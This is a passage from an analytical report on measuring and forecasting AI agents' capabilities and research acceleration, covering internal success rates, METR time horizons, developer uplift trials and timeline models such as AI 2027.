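In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is compatible with the success rates only because the definition allows human direction and doesn't require a particular success rate. If we extend the October figures along METR's curve, agents would complete about a sixth of three-day tasks without help.

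### From 79% to 25%

Averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) makes the same contrast in its headline, but its description gives the second figure as a 75% failure rate, which again counts tasks that agents finished with help as failures.

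The contrast makes sense because a training run that goes wrong usually leaves traces in its logs, and an agent that watches for them doesn't have to change anything. Inference code has to be correct, run very fast, and fit into a large existing system, so an attempt can fall short in more ways.

Researchers hand over little high-level planning to agents. It made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, according to the September report. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". That fits METR's finding that none of the evaluations AI designed for METR's staff was useful.

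Google has published less detail about its own research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's latest model, finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, but finds that agents are automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

### When researchers change what they delegate

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. A change in the mix of tasks can raise the figure even if the agents haven't improved, or hide improvement that did occur.

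Suppose researchers have routine tasks and hard tasks, and the agent succeeds at 80% of the routine ones and 20% of the hard ones. If they delegate equal numbers of each, its average success rate is 50%. The table shows what happens if they then change what they delegate.

| Situation | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | Share that are routine | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
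| Same agent, researchers avoid hard tasks | 80% | 20% | 80% | 68% |
| Better agent, researchers try more hard tasks | 90% | 40% | 20% | 50% |

In the second row, the agent has not improved. In the third, the agent succeeds twice as often at hard tasks, but the average success rate is unchanged.

There is evidence of both effects at OpenAI. Between January and August, researchers' use of agents to monitor runs, the kind of work agents do best, grew notably. If researchers delegated only monitoring and inference code, raising monitoring's share from zero to 39% would lift the average success rate from 25% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. On the other hand, OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. The median researcher's daily use of agents also rose, from a little over $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Part of that increase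 may reflect more expensive models, but people who delegate much more work presumably also delegate tasks they would once have done themselves.

Grouping tasks by how long they take people removes part of the problem, because a shift towards longer tasks can't lower the success rate within a group. It doesn't help when tasks take people equally long but differ in difficulty for an AI. For example, a three-hour monitoring job is probably very different in difficulty from three hours of work on inference code.

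Less supervision could also raise the figures. By October, more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of four or more agents running at once. Someone running four agents has less time to interrupt each one. Some tasks that would have counted as assisted in March may therefore count as unassisted in October, even though the agent would have completed them alone in both months.

Such changes probably don't explain the whole rise, because agents also improved a lot on fixed task suites over the same months. OpenAI could measure how much they explain by giving October's agents a random sample of March's tasks, and March's agents some of October's. Even publishing the success rate for each kind of work in both months would help, because readers could then compare the months using the same mix of work.

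### Naam's case against the charts

Naam thinks these data show that METR's trend and the AI 2027 scenario badly overstate what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

Naam uses a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines its results on many benchmarks into one number, to predict the time horizon that METR would find. Naam compares this benchmark horizon with the length of task at which OpenAI's and Google's agents succeed 80% of the time, estimated from the companies' internal data. The benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the AI 2027 scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

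Naam also estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. In practice, then, agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person around ten minutes, not the three days' work that a reader would expect from the benchmark figure alone.

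Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks' need for tasks that a program can score, a weakness that METR's staff also acknowledge. Some complaints about individual models also describe a gap between scores and real use. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covers a report that Gemini 4 did worse in real use than its scores suggested. Google disputed the report.

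### What the factor of 33 contains

The benchmark horizons are inferred from a general index, which may be a poor guide to one particular measure. The 26.7-hour figure does look too high. With a β of 0.8, it corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, whereas reports on METR's November results describe the latest models as finishing tasks of about one week. This problem affects the factor of 33 less, because that factor compares the index and the internal data for the same models, and it implies an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours, or a 50% horizon of 37 hours, which is close to a working week.

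Differences in the human times could explain more of the gap. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers on some tasks. OpenAI's time bands refer to how long "a human" would take. If the classifier estimates times for a researcher who knows the code, it would give the same task a much shorter time than METR does, which alone could shrink the factor of 33 to between 2 and 7, but the factor wouldn't change if it estimates times for a newcomer. Ordinary errors in METR's human times are a much weaker explanation, since ErnestScribbler found that they could change horizons by a factor of only 2.3.

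Critics also point out that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that lies in someone else's system, or to make an unworkable idea work. Such tasks shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.8, that makes the 80% horizon almost six times shorter, while the 50% horizon shrinks by only about a third. If a fifth of tasks are impossible, even the best agent has no 80% horizon.

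Naam's choice of an 80% standard therefore makes the gap look larger. We can check this by fitting METR's curve to the two October success rates, treating the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The fitted 80% horizon is 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12. The 50% horizon is 2 hours 13 minutes, about 17 times shorter than the 37 hours inferred from benchmarks. That gap is still large, but it is half the size of the one in Naam's headline.

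Even if Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies whose data Naam used, its lead wouldn't explain much of the gap in results. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is 18 months of progress, and there is little sign that Anthropic is that far ahead of OpenAI. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, but The Rundown AI explains that this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's. It weights tasks by human working time, relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and counts a task if Claude completed most of it from a broad prompt under supervision. Naam is right that Anthropic could settle the question by publishing comparable data.

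The effects of these explanations multiply, so impossible tasks and insiders' working times could together account for the whole factor of 33, even if agents did no worse on realistic work. Nobody has shown that these two effects explain the whole gap, and the earlier evidence on messy tasks gives good reason to think that part of it comes from agents doing worse on realistic work.

### Is the gap widening?

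The claim that the gap is widening matters more to a forecaster than the gap's size, because a constant factor of 17 to 33 would delay when agents reach a given horizon by only about 15 to 18 months at the current pace.

The answer depends on whether the steepness of METR's curve, β, can differ between months. The table applies the curve to the March and October success rates, first letting β differ and then fixing it at 0.8 for both months.

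| Method | Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness fitted each month | 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Steepness fitted each month | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| β = 0.8 in both months | 50% | 34 minutes | 2 hours 27 minutes | 3.3 months |
| β = 0.8 in both months | 80% | 6 minutes | 26 minutes | 3.3 months |

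The second row is weaker support for Naam than it looks. Its 80% horizon barely grew in seven months, but no agent in these data came close to 80% success. The 80% horizons are extrapolated from tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of a few minutes, and a small change in the slope changes them a lot. With a fixed slope, the same four success rates give a doubling time slightly shorter than METR's 3.6 months, and the gap doesn't widen.

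Two bands in two months are too little data to say which method is better. Barry's finding that one slope for all models predicts METR's results better than separate slopes supports the fixed slope, though real research tasks may behave differently. Naam's own comparison covers a shorter period, June to October, so a change in delegation could easily hide the trend. Success rates on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes would be much more informative, since they would measure the 80% horizon directly.

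The internal data are therefore weak evidence that agents are improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, because OpenAI's success rates at 50% grew at roughly the benchmark pace, and changes in delegation could have raised or lowered the measured growth.

### Code changes on GitHub

Agents inside an AI company have expert users and almost unlimited computing power. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) studies agents' work outside such companies, using more than 456,000 pull requests that five coding agents made to some 61,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Projects accepted the agents' changes less often than people's, even though the agents' changes were structurally simpler.

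Since simpler changes should be easier to accept, the raw difference probably understates how far the agents of 2025 lagged behind people on equally complex work. But acceptance is a rough measure of success. It can make an agent look better than it is, because a developer may repair the agent's change before the project accepts it, or throw away five bad attempts and submit only the sixth. A project may also reject a good change because somebody else has already solved the problem. One developer submitted as many pull requests in three days with an agent as in the previous three years, and reviewers may have less patience with changes that arrive at that rate.

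The data are also more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of how well today's agents perform. They are more useful as a reminder that people filter agents' work both before and after it is submitted. OpenAI's classifier assesses sessions, including unsuccessful ones, while GitHub mainly shows the attempts that somebody thought worth submitting.

### The port of Bun

People also cite single large projects as evidence of what agents can do. One of the best known is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. At 500 lines a day, which would be fast, a programmer working alone would have needed more than four years.

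This is far beyond the few hours at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time, but the two findings don't conflict. An engineer supervised the port throughout, so it wouldn't count as a success without intervention. A port is also unusually easy to check, because anyone can run the old and new programs and compare the results. Much of the work divides into parts that agents can translate at the same time. METR's rule against counting a bundle of short tasks as a long one would apply to some of it, though somebody still had to make the parts work together.

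A single success proves that something is possible, which is useful here because before 2026 a forecaster could reasonably have doubted that agents could keep half a million lines of code consistent under any amount of supervision. But we can't estimate a success rate from one success. If 50 teams attempted ports of this size and five succeeded, readers would probably hear only about the five. Sumner also isn't a typical customer, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in late 2025.

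To turn such stories into evidence about success rates, someone would have to list ports when teams start them, then record how many they finish, how many hours people spend supervising, and how many faults turn up after release. A run of successes on that list would be far more useful to a forecaster than another spectacular example. It would still be weak evidence about new programs, which have no old version to copy and require people to decide what the software should do.

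## How much are agents speeding up software and AI research?

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, mainly because of AI. Economists who tracked about 700 software firms found that after adopting coding agents, the firms wrote about 30% more code but did not finish measurably more work. Both findings could be right, because "speed-up" can mean the time AI saves on a task, the rise in a worker's output or the change in the pace of AI progress, and these can differ several-fold.

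### From a faster task to faster progress

Suppose agents let a researcher write code five times as fast, and coding used to fill half the working week. The coding now takes a tenth of the week, so the same work takes 60% as long and the researcher's output rises to about 1.7 times its previous level. This assumes the researcher fills the spare time with equally valuable work.

Output is hard to measure when people do many different things. Under the definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI makes staff four times as productive if their company would be just as happy to give up AI entirely and have everyone work four times as fast, including in meetings and thinking as well as coding.

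The pace of AI progress rises by less than staff output, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. If staff become 1.7 times as productive and C stays the same, software progress speeds up by a factor of 1.7^0.55, or about 1.3.

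AI progress also comes from larger training runs, which depend on how many chips a company has. If software normally accounts for 60% of progress, and making staff 1.7 times as productive speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.3, the overall pace becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.3, or about 1.2 times the old one. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of productivity.

| Staff productivity | Software progress | Overall pace of AI progress |
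|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 4.1 times | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 times | 2.7 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.8 times |

So a 1.7-fold faster pace would require staff to be about four times as productive. If labour's exponent were 0.4 instead of 0.55, they would have to be almost seven times as productive.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly reasons that AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive to double the overall pace of progress at first. She thinks the required multiple may now be about ten. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the number of human researchers isn't growing any faster, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new speed. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but people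 are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

### METR's trials with developers

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up software development comes from a trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source code they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

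The developers may have spent some of the extra time repairing the AI's work, since METR (2025) found that an agent's code for some of the same tasks very rarely passed manual review. Agents have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is now mostly of historical interest. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because AI companies continue to ask their staff how much AI helps.

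In February, METR (2026) reported a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the time overall. If the developer withheld three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving would be only 14%.

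METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part. Some developers now ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure of what they got done. If three tasks would each take two hours alone, a developer who works on them in parallel and finishes them all after three hours has spent longer on each one, but has done six hours' work in three. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

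A later trial avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

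Everyone kept access to AI and nobody could choose which task to submit, so the comparison is cleaner. But it measures a newer model's advantage over an older one, and the advantage over having no AI could be much larger. It was also a pilot with a single task whose result was easy to measure, and agents do best on that kind of work.

### More code but no more finished software

In a study that Ars Technica covered in October 2026, the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton examined the output of whole firms, using records from Jellyfish, which engineering departments use to monitor their own work. Agents significantly increased the amount of code that developers produced, but not the amount of software that companies shipped, according to a summary quoted in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck.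 That's the Good News* (2026) reports that the November revision of the study covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026.

Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) gives the main results of the earlier version, which covered 718 firms. The firms wrote about 30% more lines of code after adopting agents but didn't resolve significantly more issues. Human review was the bottleneck. A junior engineer told the economists that the only senior colleague who could approve changes to a project had time to look about once a week.

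If a team has one reviewer with ten hours a week and each change takes an hour to review, the team can finish at most ten changes a week, however many its agents write. Worse drafts would lower that limit by taking longer to review. Reviewers in the study asked for nearly twice as many corrections per pull request as before, although the pull requests were no larger, which suggests that the quality of the agents' drafts was a problem as well as the quantity. Better agents should relieve the bottleneck if quality is the main problem, but if the main problem is the number of changes that need human approval, firms will have to change their rules or trust AI to do the reviewing.

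The study has limits. Firms chose when to adopt agents, and some may have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would slow reviews whether or not agents wrote the code. The amount of work in each resolved issue can also vary, so if engineers started putting more into each one, they could get more done without resolving more issues.

A working paper by researchers at MIT and Wharton, described by Quartz (2026), found a similar pattern. It combined public GitHub data with internal Microsoft records to follow code from writing to release. Autocomplete tools increased the amount of code that developers submitted for review by about 40%, and adding conversational assistants raised this to 140%. For agents that edit code alongside a developer, IT Brew reports a 741% increase in lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. Each release may contain more than it used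 to, so output may have grown by more than 20%, but it's very unlikely to have grown as much as the number of lines of code did.

Anthropic's own figures need the same caution. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Measuring how much faster Anthropic's research was going required looking at the models it produced.

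### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's AI development between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models and staff surveys, although METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

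The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the best score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. A ratio of two means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate | Range |
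|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of analysing it | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 times | |

The lowest of these figures would mean hardly anything had changed. METR offers two possible explanations for the ratio falling to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's models alone would be the better guide.

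Mowshowitz points out that adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no lasting change of pace.

METR lists other ways the estimate could be wrong. The earlier rate may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Anthropic's models also now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, on which agents do better than on messy ones. Lewis's objection that AI capability has no scale with equal units applies to AECI too, so the score could rise twice as fast without research moving twice as fast.

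### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, since if the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, though it thinks factors other than AI helped start it in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

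Tadepalli doubts the 80% because the estimate may leave out computing power for experiments, which is separate from that used for the final training run. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. With a fixed supply of chips, staff would have to be six times as productive to double the overall pace. If computing power for experiments grew in step with labour, each would have to grow only by a factor of 2.7.

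In Greenblatt's model, labour would then account for 55% of the faster software progress and computing power for the other 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives AI a share of about 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half. This assumes that Anthropic expanded its experiments that much, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. One could also credit AI with the extra experiments, since without it nobody would have had time to run them. But the distinction matters for forecasting, because if the acceleration needs ever more chips for experiments, it can last only as long as Anthropic can get them.

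It also affects what the assessment implies about the limits on automated research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that if extra labour has already doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computing power, the strongest claims that experiments will hold back AI research must be wrong. Davidson still thinks such a shortage could appear later. If Tadepalli is right, Davidson's argument is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic would have avoided the shortage partly by buying more computing power.

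### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic's stated reason for redacting most of the key evidence, according to METR, was to withhold information that could help other AI developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that its findings depended on redacted evidence, but readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80% or behind METR's statement that it saw no obvious bottleneck ahead.

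Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some reason to trust METR's independence. In its original review of the February report, METR (2026) wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In its review of the next report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic on an important point, finding it plausible that these models had already crossed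 the company's early-warning threshold.

The public version of that August report was also more definite than the private one, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. An outsider who read only the public version would have had the right number but been far too confident that it was below two.

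### Better evidence than a test score, but harder to check

Forecasters give research acceleration more weight than test scores because it requires fewer assumptions. To predict faster research from a time horizon, they have to assume that success on tests carries over to real work, that researchers delegate the work, and that neither review nor a shortage of computing power cancels the gain. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast because of AI, these assumptions already hold to some extent. Research acceleration is also what matters for a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

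The result was also surprising, which makes it more informative. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November. The group later named METR's report as the biggest single reason it revised its forecasts.

However, the public part of METR's case is built from test scores. AECI combines benchmarks, so it shares their bias towards clean tasks, and the evidence that would connect it to the research process is mostly redacted. Readers who treat the assessment as much stronger evidence than a benchmark trend are therefore relying on METR's judgement of evidence they haven't seen. That may well be reasonable, but they should be less confident than if they could see it.

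OpenAI's success rates on research tasks show how often agents finish delegated work, but not how much that work contributes to the next model. Measuring the speedup directly would require a comparison, and no leading AI company is going to stop using AI for a year to provide one. A company may also use its best models internally for months before outsiders can test them, and only the company knows how much computing power its experiments use. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that until now most such information has come from the AI companies themselves. METR could look inside Anthropic only because the company invited it, and METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

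## How does a growth rate become an arrival date?

The simplest way to turn a growth rate into an arrival date is to choose the time horizon that a milestone requires, count the doublings between it and today's horizon, and multiply by the doubling time:

T = d × log₂(H/h)

Here T is the time until the milestone, d is the doubling time, H is the required horizon and h is the present one.

Suppose the best agents have a horizon of 40 hours (a working week) and the milestone requires 2,000 hours (a working year). The horizon has to grow fiftyfold, which is 5.6 doublings. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimated, this takes 20 months. The ends of their interval, 2.1 and 4.9 months, give 12 and 28 months, and the older doubling time of seven months gives 40 months.

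Requiring a time horizon eight times longer adds three doublings, whatever the starting point. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds another two and a half doublings if β is 0.8, because the 80% horizon is then 5.7 times shorter than the 50% horizon. The table gives the waiting time in months.

| Requirement | Doublings | d = 2.1 | d = 3.6 | d = 4.9 | d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours, 50% success | 5.6 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 40 |
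| 2,000 hours, 80% success | 8.1 | 17 | 29 | 40 | 57 |
| 16,000 hours, 50% success | 8.6 | 18 | 31 | 42 | 61 |
| 16,000 hours, 80% success | 11.1 | 23 | 40 | 55 | 78 |

The arrival times in the table range from one year to six and a half years, though every row describes the same agents. An error in the estimate of today's horizon usually matters less than the assumptions that differ between rows. If today's horizon is actually 20 hours, every arrival date is one doubling time later.

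### How long a horizon is long enough?

METR's original study used a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, as its threshold. One reason, according to the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, is that new employees need about a month to start being useful. Getting from a 40-hour horizon to that threshold takes two doublings, or about seven months at the current pace.

Other forecasters require far more. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated the 80% horizon of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could replace a company's programmers while working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half. Lifland's was ten working years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

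Lifland's estimate for real programming projects, timed against the best engineers, was six months, far less than 1,200 years. He multiplied it by 20 because METR's tasks are cleaner than real ones and its testers were slower than the best engineers. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with OpenAI's internal data suggests a similar factor of 33. But nobody has measured the right factor, and using Naam's instead of making no adjustment adds five doublings.

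### When each doubling takes less time than the last

Under superexponential growth, the doubling time itself shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 3.24 months and the third 2.92. The time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

T = d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so T can never exceed d/0.1, which is ten times the first doubling, or 36 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those three years. If each doubling takes a fraction a less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after d/a. Before then, it follows the curve

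h(t) = h₀ × (1 − at/d)^(−k), where k = log 2 / −log(1 − a)

With a = 0.1, k is about 6.6. The bracket reaches zero when t = d/a, and the horizon goes to infinity.

The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months. It also includes the opposite case, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last.

| Required horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
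|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| 8 working years | 22 months | 31 months | 46 months |
| 125 working years | 26 months | 45 months | 84 months |
| 1 million working years | 34 months | 92 months | 376 months |

The required horizon barely affects the arrival date in the superexponential column, where a horizon of a million years takes only seven months longer to reach than one of 125 years. The date depends much more on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 72 months instead of 36.

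The best argument for superexponential growth is that people don't need a separate skill for every length of project. The AI Futures Project uses the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over 20 years by working on one stage at a time. Someone who can plan, track progress and pick up new skills can work on a project of almost any length. An AI should therefore need to learn more to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, although both are roughly 100,000-fold increases.

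The pseudonymous physicist titotal doubts this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. An amateur with tutorials can often manage a week-long programming job, but a year-long one usually takes someone with years of experience. AIs also have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. If titotal is right, doublings could get harder as tasks get longer.

Some forecasters also argue that an AI that outperforms people at every length of task must have an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually reach infinity. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that a superhuman AI only needs a horizon longer than any task one person could complete in a lifetime. Lifland and Jurkovic themselves pointed out that METR measures whether the agent succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. If an AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, as people's does,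 its horizon will stay finite however superhuman it becomes.

The skills argument is a decent reason to expect long doublings to get easier at some point, but it doesn't show when that starts or how quickly it happens, and the arrival date depends on both. The faster growth since 2024 doesn't settle either question, because the expansion of reinforcement learning explains that growth about as well as easier doublings do.

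### The timelines model behind AI 2027

The scenario AI 2027 drew on this kind of extrapolation. Lifland and Jurkovic started from the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of the time, which was 15 minutes, and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. They assigned a probability of 40 to 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, 45 to 50% to constant doubling times, and 10% to lengthening ones. They then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they release, and sped up the projected progress to account for AI's help with research. They ran thousands of simulations with different values to produce a distribution of dates.

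Using the two forecasters' central values without the adjustments shows what drives the result. Jurkovic's requirement of a month and a half is 9.9 doublings from 15 minutes, and Lifland's ten years is 16.3. These take 45 and 73 months if every doubling takes the same time, but 29 and 37 months if each is faster than the last, as on the superexponential curve. Although the two requirements differ by a factor of more than 80, the superexponential dates are only eight months apart.

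titotal's main objection is to this curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a 10% reduction each time, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, or around the start of 2029. It does so whatever the starting horizon. An AI that could only manage tasks of a nanosecond would reach a trillion-year horizon by the same date. One reader tested this by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026.

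Lifland had argued that the probability of superexponential growth should depend on the starting horizon, so anyone who enters a much shorter horizon should also lower that probability. This is a reasonable defence of the model's numbers, but it means the forecast depends on a judgement that growth is about to become superexponential, which can't be settled from past data. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data and could hardly tell the fits apart, yet one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months. Moss later analysed more data and likewise found four curves that could not be distinguished.

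titotal also ran the model backwards. Its formula for AI's help with research implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI was 3 to 30%. A model that gets the recent past wrong in this way probably exaggerates how quickly the help will grow.

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, in response to earlier feedback. His median forecast for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change added 13 months by better accounting for diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement in software takes more research than the last. Another change added five months by letting the chance of superexponential growth rise gradually as horizons lengthen.

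Lifland put more weight on a second method. It starts from the date when agents match the best people on RE-Bench, then adds time for each ability they would still lack, such as six months for working without outside feedback. It gave later dates, with a median of December 2028, which the same revision moved to March 2030. The forecasters later found a bug in this method that overstated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the milestone. In their example, research at the halfway point should have been going 1.87 times as fast as normal, but the code had it going 3.06 times as fast. The bug had moved the median by about nine months.

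### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced this in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which extends the horizon trend as a function of "effective compute" instead of calendar time. A model's effective compute is the computing power that today's methods would need to train an equally capable model, so it grows when companies buy more chips and when they find better methods.

The model first calculates how much growth in effective compute has accompanied each doubling of the time horizon. It extends that relationship to the horizon an Automated Coder would need to estimate the effective compute required. It uses time horizons only for this estimate. It then draws an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, which passes through an estimate of today's share and reaches 100% at the Automated Coder.

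From there the model is a feedback loop. As AI does more of the coding, researchers can run experiments sooner. More experiments and better research taste improve the software, and better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding. Computing power for experiments limits the gain from each pass through the loop, and good ideas get harder to find.

AI's help with AI development and the supply of chips can both change how long a doubling takes. Suppose the Automated Coder is 20 months away at today's pace. If AI's help makes progress 1.5 times as fast on average, the Automated Coder arrives in a little over 13 months. If a chip shortage halves the pace instead, it arrives in 40 months.

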